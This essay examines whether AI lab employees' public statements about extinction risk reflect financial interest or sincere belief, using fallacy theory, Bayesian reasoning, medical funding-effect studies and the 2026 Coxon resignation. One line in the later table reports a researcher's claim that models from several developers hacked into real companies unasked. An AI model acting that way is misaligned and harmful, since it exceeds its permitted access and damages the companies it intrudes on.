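Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. In online comments from about 2008, he wrote that most AI researchers he talked to thought it was "nuts" to worry about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to solve the safety problem before anyone built AGI. Legg expected another team to build it before then and preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, even if that meant "a machine that will only probably kill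 us". In a 2009 post, later shared as *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he proposed "a kind of AGI VC company", a venture capital fund that would back several teams and begin serious work on safety once one of them made serious progress.

In early 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine need not be hostile, and might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

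Dario Amodei was less alarmed when he discussed the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Yudkowsky described an AI that wants as many smiling faces as possible and fills the universe with them, and Amodei found failures of that type implausible. Amodei also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions, while Yudkowsky expected such an AI to be opaque at first. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei doubts that an AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because it used statistical methods that nobody fully understood.

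More than seven years before Anthropic existed, Yudkowsky and Amodei were already having much the same argument as they are now. Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models and studies their internals.

There was also little money in worrying about AI risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and mentioned a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants. The two institutes' combined annual budget was less than a twentieth of the mean Anthropic employee's equity when the company listed.

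These texts are good evidence against the theory that labs invented the danger to advertise their products, because the labs' founders described the danger before they had products. But Altman's text is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because he was already interested in the business as well as worried. He was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and in May 2015 he wrote to Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that in June he told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

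The early texts are much less useful against the charge that labs play the danger down. A founder who feared AI in 2009 may have talked himself into feeling safer since. Checking this would require knowing whether his estimate of the danger rose or fell as he got richer. Amodei grew more alarmed, going from finding some of the classic scenarios implausible to giving a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. That is the opposite of what we would expect if he were reasoning his way to comfort. Someone who thinks alarm is profitable will say the change suited his interests, but AI also improved enormously in those years, which would give anyone a reason to change their mind.

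Only a few people left such a record. Most of Anthropic's employees joined after ChatGPT had made the field lucrative, so Amodei's views in 2013 are not evidence of their motives.

### Colleagues who disagree

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger disagreed, although they had the same employer, Anthropic, and the same kind of pay. If pay determined opinion, they would have agreed. Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger posted a reply, which is quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He briefly defended his employer, writing "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", and then added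 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that other colleagues called Coxon's post "broadly accurate" and that Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

The two men had similar but not identical incentives. Mills reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, but none of it had vested, while a long-serving colleague could resign with vested shares. It is hard to say which of them had more to lose by quitting.

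Disagreement among colleagues shows that pay does not determine everyone's views, but it may still influence some of them. Suppose that 50 of a lab's 100 engineers would want to stop training larger models if they owned no shares, and that owning shares changes the minds of 20 of them. The remaining 30 would still disagree with the other 70, and both sides would be sincere, even though money had changed the views of a fifth of the engineers.

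Coxon and Hubinger both think the danger is grave and the preparations inadequate. According to The Next Web, Coxon's complaint was that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He no longer found that reason good enough, and Hubinger evidently does. Whether a less careful company would take Anthropic's place is partly a factual question, so paddo was not quite right to conclude that the disagreement "was never about the facts". It is also the question on which an employee has the clearest financial reason to prefer one answer. Hubinger does his employer no obvious favour by admitting a 10% chance of extinction, but his belief that it is still better for Anthropic to build the technology than to leave it to others lets him keep his job. He may be right, and Legg used a similar argument before he had a company, but this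 part of the case needs the most careful checking.

### Disagreement outside the labs

People who own no AI shares also disagree about AI risk, and in similar terms. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI, takes the opposite side. One of his main points in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* is that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm could be so large. Part of this disagreement may be about how to respond to small risks rather than about AI. Two people could agree that the chance is 1% and still disagree about whether that is a reason to act or a distraction from more pressing problems.

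Opinions differed even more widely when there was hardly any money in the field. Around 2011, a contributor to the forum LessWrong interviewed outside experts about AI risk. One respondent put the chance that a badly designed AI would wipe out humanity at less than one in 10²⁰. Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind by then, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

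Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that academics, politicians and charity workers signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the lab executives, and did not share the executives' possible interests. They also suggest that ChatGPT could have caused both the spread of talk about extinction and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Some critics infer instead that the talk attracted the money. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

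Most of these outsiders have some stake in the debate. Professors have reputations to defend, and Bengio now runs a nonprofit that takes money from donors who worry about AI. Their opinions also aren't fully independent of the industry's, since they read the labs' papers and sometimes train the labs' future staff. Still, Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and LeCun differ so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Experts can presumably be that wrong without anyone having paid them.

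Each side can also point to the other's money. Investors fund the labs, and Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn funds many of the groups that warn about AI. Anyone who ignored every speaker with a financial interest would ignore much of both sides and be left with the arguments. But no charity that warns about AI has anything like what Anthropic alone has committed to infrastructure. Most of the money in the debate belongs to people who want AI development to continue, so the two sides' interests do not cancel out. This imbalance may affect whose views the public hears most often, but it doesn't affect whether those views are correct.

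### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, which is poor evidence, but benzene really is a ring. The circumstantial ad hominem, as most textbooks define it, is a related fallacy in which someone concludes that a claim is false because the speaker gains if people believe it. Proof that every executive who ever warned of extinction did it to raise a share price would not change how dangerous future AI systems will be.

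The philosopher David Hitchcock doubts that people make this mistake. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, he describes a 2005 talk by Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, who showed a slide saying that people with much to lose from policy changes backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Asked what the audience should conclude, Barker said the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". When Hitchcock later suggested that such a remark usually serves as a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, Barker agreed enthusiastically. Hitchcock takes this as a sign that charges of bias are normally legitimate warnings. But Barker's first answer was harsher than his second, and an audience that heard only the first might have stopped listening to the critics. People who accuse AI safety researchers of raising concerns for money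 also don't usually mean that others should examine the researchers' papers more carefully.

Erik Krabbe and Douglas Walton (1993) worked out how much a charge of bias should count for in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* In their example, Wilma argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company, which she had not mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a valuable contribution. But they also notice that Wilma can be accused of bias if she says acid rain is a small problem, and of hypocrisy for working in coal if she says it is a serious one. They call this the Houtlosser Dilemma.

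Lab employees are in Wilma's position. An engineer can be accused of protecting her shares if she says that AI is safe, and if she says that it might kill everyone, she has to explain why she is building it. Krabbe and Walton conclude that the charge shifts the burden onto the speaker, who must then have a fair chance to meet it. Wilma could cite an independent investigation, or say that she and the rest of the board are working to reduce the pollution. Hubinger's defence of Anthropic resembles the second answer. Critics who would accept no answer are doing what Krabbe and Walton call poisoning the well, which means treating a person as so dishonest or fanatical that nothing they say could count.

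### When a motive should lower trust

A motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, also by Hitchcock, distinguishes between answering an argument and doubting a statement that rests on someone's say-so. If a lab scientist publishes a proof, her shares in the lab are irrelevant, because other mathematicians can check each step. But if she says her team tested a new model for a month and found nothing alarming, and the lab releases neither the model nor the test results, outsiders have only her word. They learn nothing from her statement if she would have said the same whatever the tests had found.

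Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, gives six questions to ask about an appeal to expert opinion: whether the source is a credible expert, whether their expertise is in the right field, what exactly they said, whether they are trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether there is evidence for the claim. Walton treats trustworthiness differently from most of the others. An expert who cannot say what evidence they have loses the argument as soon as someone asks, but a person who calls an expert untrustworthy must produce some evidence of bias or dishonesty.

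A large undisclosed shareholding would be a fair reason to raise the question of motive, but it would not settle it. Often it is better to ask for the test results, since good evidence can make up for doubts about the person presenting it. That doesn't work for Hubinger's 10%, which is a personal estimate with no test results behind it. Agreement among experts would help, but they do not agree.

People are also likely to discount claims too heavily when the speaker has a financial interest. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. For example, a reader who learns that a scientist has $10 million in shares may trust her proof a little less, even though the shares don't affect whether it is valid.

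### Sincere people with a stake, and companies with a strategy

Sincerity is a limited defence, because people can sincerely believe conclusions that their own interests have shaped. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to guess what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Students who knew before reading the file that they would represent the injured man guessed about $18,500 more than students who knew they would represent the driver. When students learned their roles only after reading the file, the gap was about $6,900.

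This result partly supports the argument from early beliefs. Legg and Altman concluded that AI could be catastrophic before they had labs to run, like the students who read the file first. But they could not have decided in 2009 or 2015 whether a particular model was safe to release in 2026, or whether their own lab was still more careful than its rivals. They and their staff make those judgments as interested parties. Early belief may explain why someone joined a lab to make AI safer, but that employee has to decide again each year whether the plan is working, with more equity at stake each time.

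A company can also act strategically while everyone in it is sincere. Suppose a lab has ten safety researchers, five of them worried and five fairly calm, and its press office offers only the calm ones for interviews. The public would get a false impression of what the lab's experts think, although none of the ten had lied or changed their mind.

Competition can lead a company to act against its employees' beliefs without any such cunning. The Next Web recounts that Amodei warned in January 2026 of a serious challenge to civilisation. In February Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, to act whether or not its rivals did. Amodei could have been sincere in January and still have thought in February that Anthropic could not keep such a commitment alone. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon told Mills.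 His complaint was about what the labs do under that pressure, and it could be right even though Hubinger is evidently sincere.

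## How to tell commercial interest from honest disagreement

Outsiders cannot observe an employee's motive for defending her lab, so they can only ask which motive makes her behaviour more probable. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the behaviour under one motive by its probability under another. If four out of five employees would defend their lab whether or not money had influenced them, the ratio is 1, and an employee's defence of her lab is no evidence of her motive.

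### What each explanation predicts

The four ways in which interest can affect speech differ in what speakers privately believe and when they came to believe it. People who lie or censor themselves hide what they believe, so their emails should differ from their interviews. That difference should shrink once they no longer have a stake, although liars still have a reason not to admit they lied. With motivated reasoning and selection, people believe what they say, so telling these two apart requires knowing what they thought before they had a stake.

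| Explanation | Private remarks | View before having a stake | View after the stake ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misstatement | Contradict public ones | Often different | May change at once |
| Motivated reasoning | Match public ones | Less convenient for the employer | Changes slowly, if at all |
| Selection effect | Match public ones | The same | The same |
| Self-censorship | Include worries missing in public | Often voiced more freely | Voiced more freely |
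| No influence | Match public ones | Differs only if the evidence did | Changes only with the evidence |

Researchers can't distinguish a selection effect from no influence by looking at a single employee. They have to compare the staff with people who turned down the job or left it.

### Tests for statements

The cleanest way to test whether an interest changes people's views is to assign the interest at random. Daniel Murrie and colleagues did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders' risk of reoffending, and misled them into believing they worked for either the prosecution or the defence. Everyone scored the same files with the same standard instruments, yet the experts who believed the prosecution was paying tended to give higher scores. Because sides were assigned at random,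 the difference can't be explained by experts choosing the side that suited their views. In follow-up surveys, described in the team's project report on the grants website Grantome, participants agreed that such bias was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it. An employee's sincere assurance that money has not influenced her is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

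The dates on which lab employees' shares vest are fairly close to random, because they depend largely on when each person joined. Two colleagues who read the same test results in the same week may have vesting dates a year apart. If employees tended to become more critical soon after their own vesting dates, regardless of what was happening in AI at the time, money would be the likely reason. One person's change of mind after joining or leaving a lab is much weaker evidence, because that person also gains or loses colleagues and confidential information. A constant view doesn't prove independence either, since a belief shaped by self-interest can last.

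A statement against interest is one that would lose the speaker money, work or standing if people believed it. It is evidence of sincerity because someone who cared only about money would rarely make it. The strength of that evidence depends on how large the loss would be and who would bear it. An engineer who warns customers about her lab's main product risks her job, so her warning is stronger evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's warning about distant dangers, which carries little risk for him. An analyst has to decide which statements would serve the speaker's interest before looking at what the speaker said. The analyst can also overlook other rewards, since someone who gives up shares may gain a large following or a job at a charity. And people sometimes give up a lot to say something false that they sincerely believe.

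Private documents are the best evidence of lying and self-censorship. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examines industry-funded research on second-hand smoke, concludes that outsiders can trace how the industry shaped scientific results to support its lobbying only because millions of pages of its internal documents are public. But private documents can't rule out motivated reasoning, because people who have persuaded themselves will say the same thing in private as in public. Documents from lawsuits and leaks are also a skewed sample, since each side picks the pages that help it, and one engineer's sarcastic message is poor evidence of what a whole company believed.

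Disagreement between people with similar incentives, such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, shows only that pay does not determine every opinion. Comparing people who have the same information but different stakes, such as a lab's employees and outside testers with equal access to its models, can be more informative. If the employees are consistently less worried, commercial interest may be the reason, but it may also be that less worried people are more likely to work at the lab.

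Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, studied selection in the same profession as Murrie's team by surveying 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty existed. Eighteen would take capital cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and their average support for the death penalty was 2.0 on a nine-point scale. The average was 3.3 among the 140 who would work for either side or for the court, and 2.7 among the 42 who refused all such work. The psychologists available for capital cases were therefore slightly more favourable to the death penalty than the whole sample, before anyone had paid them. In the same way, researchers who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build may never apply to a lab. Neal points out that selection and influence can operate together, since a lawyer may hire an expert who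 already leans one way and then push the expert further.

Readers can easily check whether a reply addresses a critic's claim or the critic, but they learn little about the replier's motive that way. People who sincerely disagree sometimes lose their tempers and get personal, and a paid spokesperson can write a courteous technical rebuttal. The check is more useful for judging the reply's merit, because a remark about a critic's motives matters only when the critic is asking people to take their word for something.

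Motivated reasoning should also produce double standards, such as dismissing a small, unreviewed study that finds a lab's model dangerous while praising an equally weak one that finds it safe. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that allegiance may affect judgements most when the evidence is poor. Defence experts judged such evidence more harshly than prosecution experts did.

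However, an honest person may also scrutinize one study more than another. Someone with good independent reasons to think a model is safe should need more evidence to conclude that it is dangerous. It is therefore fairest to compare how an employee reacts to the same flaw, such as a tiny sample, in studies that help her company and studies that harm it. The analyst should choose the pairs of studies before reading the employee's comments on them, to avoid picking the pairs that make her look worst.

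### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how to combine several pieces of evidence. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds (1 to 1) that an employee speaks from commercial interest rather than from judgement unaffected by it. The numbers in this example are invented. The employee publicly rejects a criticism of her lab. The analyst thinks the probability that she would do this is 0.9 if she speaks from interest and 0.6 if she doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

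The employee then leaves before her shares vest, and still rejects the criticism. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.02 if she spoke from interest, because the shares would normally have kept her at the company, and 0.10 if she didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2. Multiplying the previous odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.2 gives odds of 0.3 to 1, or a probability of about 23% that she spoke from interest.

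If she had done anything else, the two probabilities would have been 0.98 and 0.90, and the estimate would have risen only from 60% to 62%. Most people stay in a well-paid job whatever their motives, so staying is very weak evidence of what those motives are.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Probability that she speaks from interest |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Start at 4 to 1 in favour of interest | 55% |
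| Start at 4 to 1 against | 7% |
| Rejecting the criticism is equally probable either way | 17% |
| Leaving and still rejecting it has probability 0.05, not 0.02, if she speaks from interest | 43% |
| A rival offers her more money, so that leaving and still rejecting it is equally probable either way | 60% |

So two analysts who agree about everything the employee did can reach estimates of 7% and 55% because they started with different suspicions. They can at least see where they differ, which is harder if one of them just calls her a shill.

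The figure of 0.02 also combines two events. It would follow if 4% of employees who speak from interest left before vesting and half of those went on rejecting the criticism. Half is a guess that fits employees who were lying, since they can stop once they have no reason to continue. An employee who had persuaded herself would probably keep her belief. If nine-tenths went on rejecting the criticism instead of half, the probability would be 0.036 and the final answer would rise to 35%.

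Analysts can also err by counting repeated statements as new evidence. If the employee rejects the same criticism in five interviews, multiplying the odds by 1.5 each time raises the probability from 50% to 88%, although the last four interviews added almost nothing.

### The funding effect in medicine

Starting odds are less arbitrary if they are based on a measured record, and medicine has the best one. The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do. Lundh and colleagues (2017) estimated it for drugs and medical devices in the Cochrane systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. They searched for papers up to 2015 that compared industry-sponsored studies with others, and found 75. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body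 of Medical Science*.

Sponsored studies reported favourable results on a product's efficacy 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. For harms the ratio was 1.37, but only four papers had measured it, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsored studies reported favourable results more or less often. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies.

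Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored studies and others in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Standard quality checks therefore did not explain the bias, so a reader who finds nothing wrong with a company's methods cannot conclude that its published research gives a fair picture.

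The review is still the usual reference, and a guideline for trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, cites its figure of 1.34. The effect looked much larger when an earlier version of the review compared rival companies. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that conclusions favoured a treatment 5.9 times as often when its manufacturer sponsored the study as when the maker of the competing treatment did.

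But these ratios do not prove that money changed any results. Companies may sponsor trials of better drugs, or test them against weaker alternatives. To address this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, examined psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different funders. For example, Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was a sponsor.

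Most of that difference arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. So the published record may mislead even if every trial in it is honest. An AI lab could mislead the public in the same way by publishing only its reassuring safety research.

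The funding effect isn't universal either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite pattern in animal research on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Even there, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 other studies, though that difference could be due to chance.

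### Why a biased group does not convict an individual

The Cochrane figures suggest that sponsorship can lead to favourable conclusions, but not that it did so in a particular study. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) makes the same distinction between whether something can cause a disease and whether it did so in a particular person. The problem is familiar in court because "scientists generalize while courts particularize" (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014, *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*).

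American lawyers sometimes use a rule of thumb to infer the cause of a single case from group rates. If exposure to a chemical more than doubles the rate of a disease, more than half the cases among exposed people are surplus, so the chemical probably caused any given case. The blog Schachtman Law quotes a 1994 manual for judges that put the threshold at a relative risk of 2.0. The main Cochrane ratios are well below that. If independent studies produce 100 favourable conclusions, the same number of sponsored studies produces 134, and 34 of those, about a quarter, are surplus. Even if the sponsors' influence caused the whole surplus, any given favourable conclusion from a sponsored study would probably have been favourable without it.

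Neal reports that the largest difference in scores between the prosecution and defence groups of forensic experts was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Yet if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a lower score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 27% of the time. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that not every expert had shown bias.

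If we know nothing else about a person, a finding about their group can give us starting odds, which we should adjust as we learn more about them. But the medical figures do not apply directly to AI, because a drug trial is very different from a researcher's opinion about extinction. Nobody has measured a comparable ratio for lab employees or for the staff of charities that campaign on AI risk.

### Tests for acts

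To show that a contract or a legal demand was an attempt to silence a critic, one needs evidence of what the company meant to achieve. Courts often infer purpose from conduct. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The court said that the heavier burden on minorities could be a starting point but that such effects rarely prove intent. It also considered the history of the decision, the sequence of events, departures from normal procedure and what officials had said at the time. Similarly, a critic's fear does not prove that a company meant to frighten anyone.

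If a measure is much broader than its stated purpose requires, that suggests it has another purpose. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive against lawsuits whose main aim is to deter people from speaking on matters of public interest, and it lists excessive claims among the signs of such an aim. A company that says it is looking for a rival's payments to a critic needs financial records and the critic's correspondence with that rival. If it also demands the critic's emails to legislators, the stated purpose does not explain that demand. But lawyers often ask for more than they need and expect to bargain, so one should compare the demand with those the same lawyers make when nobody has criticised their client. Breadth alone also does not make a lawsuit abusive under the directive, which exempts well-founded claims.

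It also matters which groups a company spared. Imagine 20 groups with equally plausible links to a rival, ten that criticise the company and ten that support it. If the company sends six demands, all to critics, chance is a poor explanation, because a random draw would produce that result about once in 185 tries. This reasoning depends on the links being equally plausible. If the critics had closer links to the rival, the company would have picked them for the reason it gave. In *Arlington Heights* the court found no proof of discrimination, partly because the village had adopted its zoning policy long before the housing project and had applied it fairly consistently.

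A short gap between criticism and a company's legal action suggests retaliation. The Ninth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, listed three kinds of evidence that an employer dismissed someone in retaliation: very close timing, expressed opposition to what the employee did, or a false explanation for the dismissal. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employee claimed that a school district had transferred her in retaliation. KMM's *Employment Discrimination* (2001) quotes the court's view that a 20-month delay suggested no causal link. The court added that an employer going ahead with a step it was already considering was "no evidence whatsoever of causality". A draft of the legal action dated before the criticism would therefore help a company's defence. Even close timing can be misleading if the same event, such as a restructuring, prompted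 both the criticism and the legal action.

A company that narrows a demand when challenged may have asked for too much by mistake, or it may have already achieved its aim if the critic has spent a month's budget on lawyers and other groups have noticed. The EU directive accounts for this by allowing penalties for bringing a claim even if the claimant later withdraws or amends it. Narrowing is better evidence of good faith when it comes quickly and before any publicity. A refusal to narrow is stronger evidence of motive, especially if the critic has already offered everything that the stated purpose requires.

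A company can want both to get information and to silence critics. In *Arlington Heights*, the Supreme Court said that if a plaintiff proved that an improper purpose played a part in a village's decision, the village would have to show that it would have made the same decision anyway. The equivalent question about OpenAI's exit contracts, or its subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project, is whether the company would have used the same terms with people who had never criticised it and were unlikely to start.

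## How lab staff answer critics, and whether their answers follow their interests

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, several people who still worked there replied to him publicly within days. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He announced his departure in seven posts on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff do understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first".

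### What Coxon alleged and what he gave up

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was afraid that it would, perhaps by skipping steps in the oversight process. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing on. The Next Web points out that he never called the safety work at either company fake. In posts that paddo quotes, he wrote that the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

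He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. If he had wanted money as well as attention, he could have waited for them to vest before leaving. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so in theory he could profit if his warning drove Anthropic's customers to its main rival. But that probably wasn't his plan, because he also wrote that OpenAI's staff understand the danger less well than Anthropic's.

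His timing is therefore good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show how much he knew. Sceptics who attacked the resignation online also disputed that he had been at the company for four months. According to paddo, some said six weeks, and the Daily Caller reported that he joined in July. By any of these accounts he had not been there long, and he worked on making models more capable rather than safer. He therefore had no safety team's budget to defend, but he also had less direct knowledge of the safety work than the colleagues who answered him.

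### Colleagues who agreed, in part

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He considered the risk from current models low.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks said that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors lead companies to keep building a technology that they think could kill everyone. He wrote that researchers cannot reliably align these systems and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, also endorsed Coxon's account, according to Lichtenberg. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*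 (2026) collected similar warnings from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

These replies contain some claims that would help Anthropic if people believed them and others that would hurt it.

| Claim | Who made it | Likely effect on Anthropic if believed |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger | Alarms customers and legislators, but may impress investors |
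| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Harmful |
| Anthropic is trying its best | Hubinger | Helpful |
| Current models pose little risk | Hubinger | Helpful, since it sells them |
| Commercial pressure is one reason labs keep building | Marks | Harmful |
| Models from several developers have hacked into real companies unasked | Marks | Harmful |

A press officer would have kept the two claims that help Anthropic and cut most of the rest. Still, Hubinger is reassuring about the products Anthropic sells and alarmed about systems that do not exist yet. One would expect this from a company that warns about the distant future while protecting its current sales, but also from a researcher who thinks today's models are too weak to do much damage. His reply alone does not show which explanation is right.

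A claim can hurt the company without hurting the employee who makes it. Marks and Hubinger were agreeing with a post that other colleagues had endorsed, and Anthropic's chief executive had already given a similar estimate. They probably risked less than Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who criticised his employer's treatment of outside groups in October 2025 and wrote that he might be endangering his career by doing so. Marks and Hubinger's replies are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates this kind of alarm, but only moderate evidence that they would speak up if it did not.

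Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If shares made people complacent, senior staff would be less concerned, because they usually own the most. But many of them joined when worry about AI was a common reason to join. They also have more vested shares and more secure positions, so they may find it easier to admit to a worry that junior staff also have. Marks was giving an impression, and it would take an anonymous survey broken down by rank to find out which explanation is right.

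### What staff had kept to themselves

Coxon accused his former colleagues of a kind of self-censorship. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He told WIRED that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026).

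If he is right, people at the labs are more frightened in private than in public, which counts against the theory that labs exaggerate danger to advertise their products. He also suggests that they soften their warnings to sound sensible. That motive is fear of ridicule rather than financial interest, so they would still have it if they sold their shares.

Zvi Mowshowitz had applied the term "preference cascade" to the episode, and paddo uses it for the replies, meaning that people who have hidden a view begin to state it once others have. That can only partly explain the replies, because fear of AI was already public. Amodei had published his own estimate, and many lab employees had signed a public letter in July. According to The Next Web, the real news was that the person responsible for the work had said, under his own name, that his employer had no plan and was not clearly on track to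 find one.

The companies said much less than their staff. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's statement does not answer the criticism, since even the strongest safeguards in the industry may be too weak.

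Such caution may simply reflect securities law. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and US law limits what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Lawyers usually tell staff at such a company to be careful too, which makes the posts by Hubinger and Marks more striking. Marks and two OpenAI safety researchers labelled their posts as personal, but readers can't tell from the label whether an employer required it or what else the employer's rules forbid.

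On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he shared Coxon's worry about recursive self-improvement, "including at Anthropic". The next day he told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thus accepted Coxon's account of the danger but rejected the temporary ban, which would have cost his company the most. Amodei's agreement, paddo wrote, "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair on 13 September, when Amodei had only made statements.

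### Replies that dispute or mock the critic

Lab staff are less accommodating when a critic attacks their honesty. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. On a podcast that July, Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Fortune (2025) describes the interview as candid and emotionally charged. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Amodei used X, where he seldom posts, to defend Anthropic's position on regulation and the way it talks about risk.

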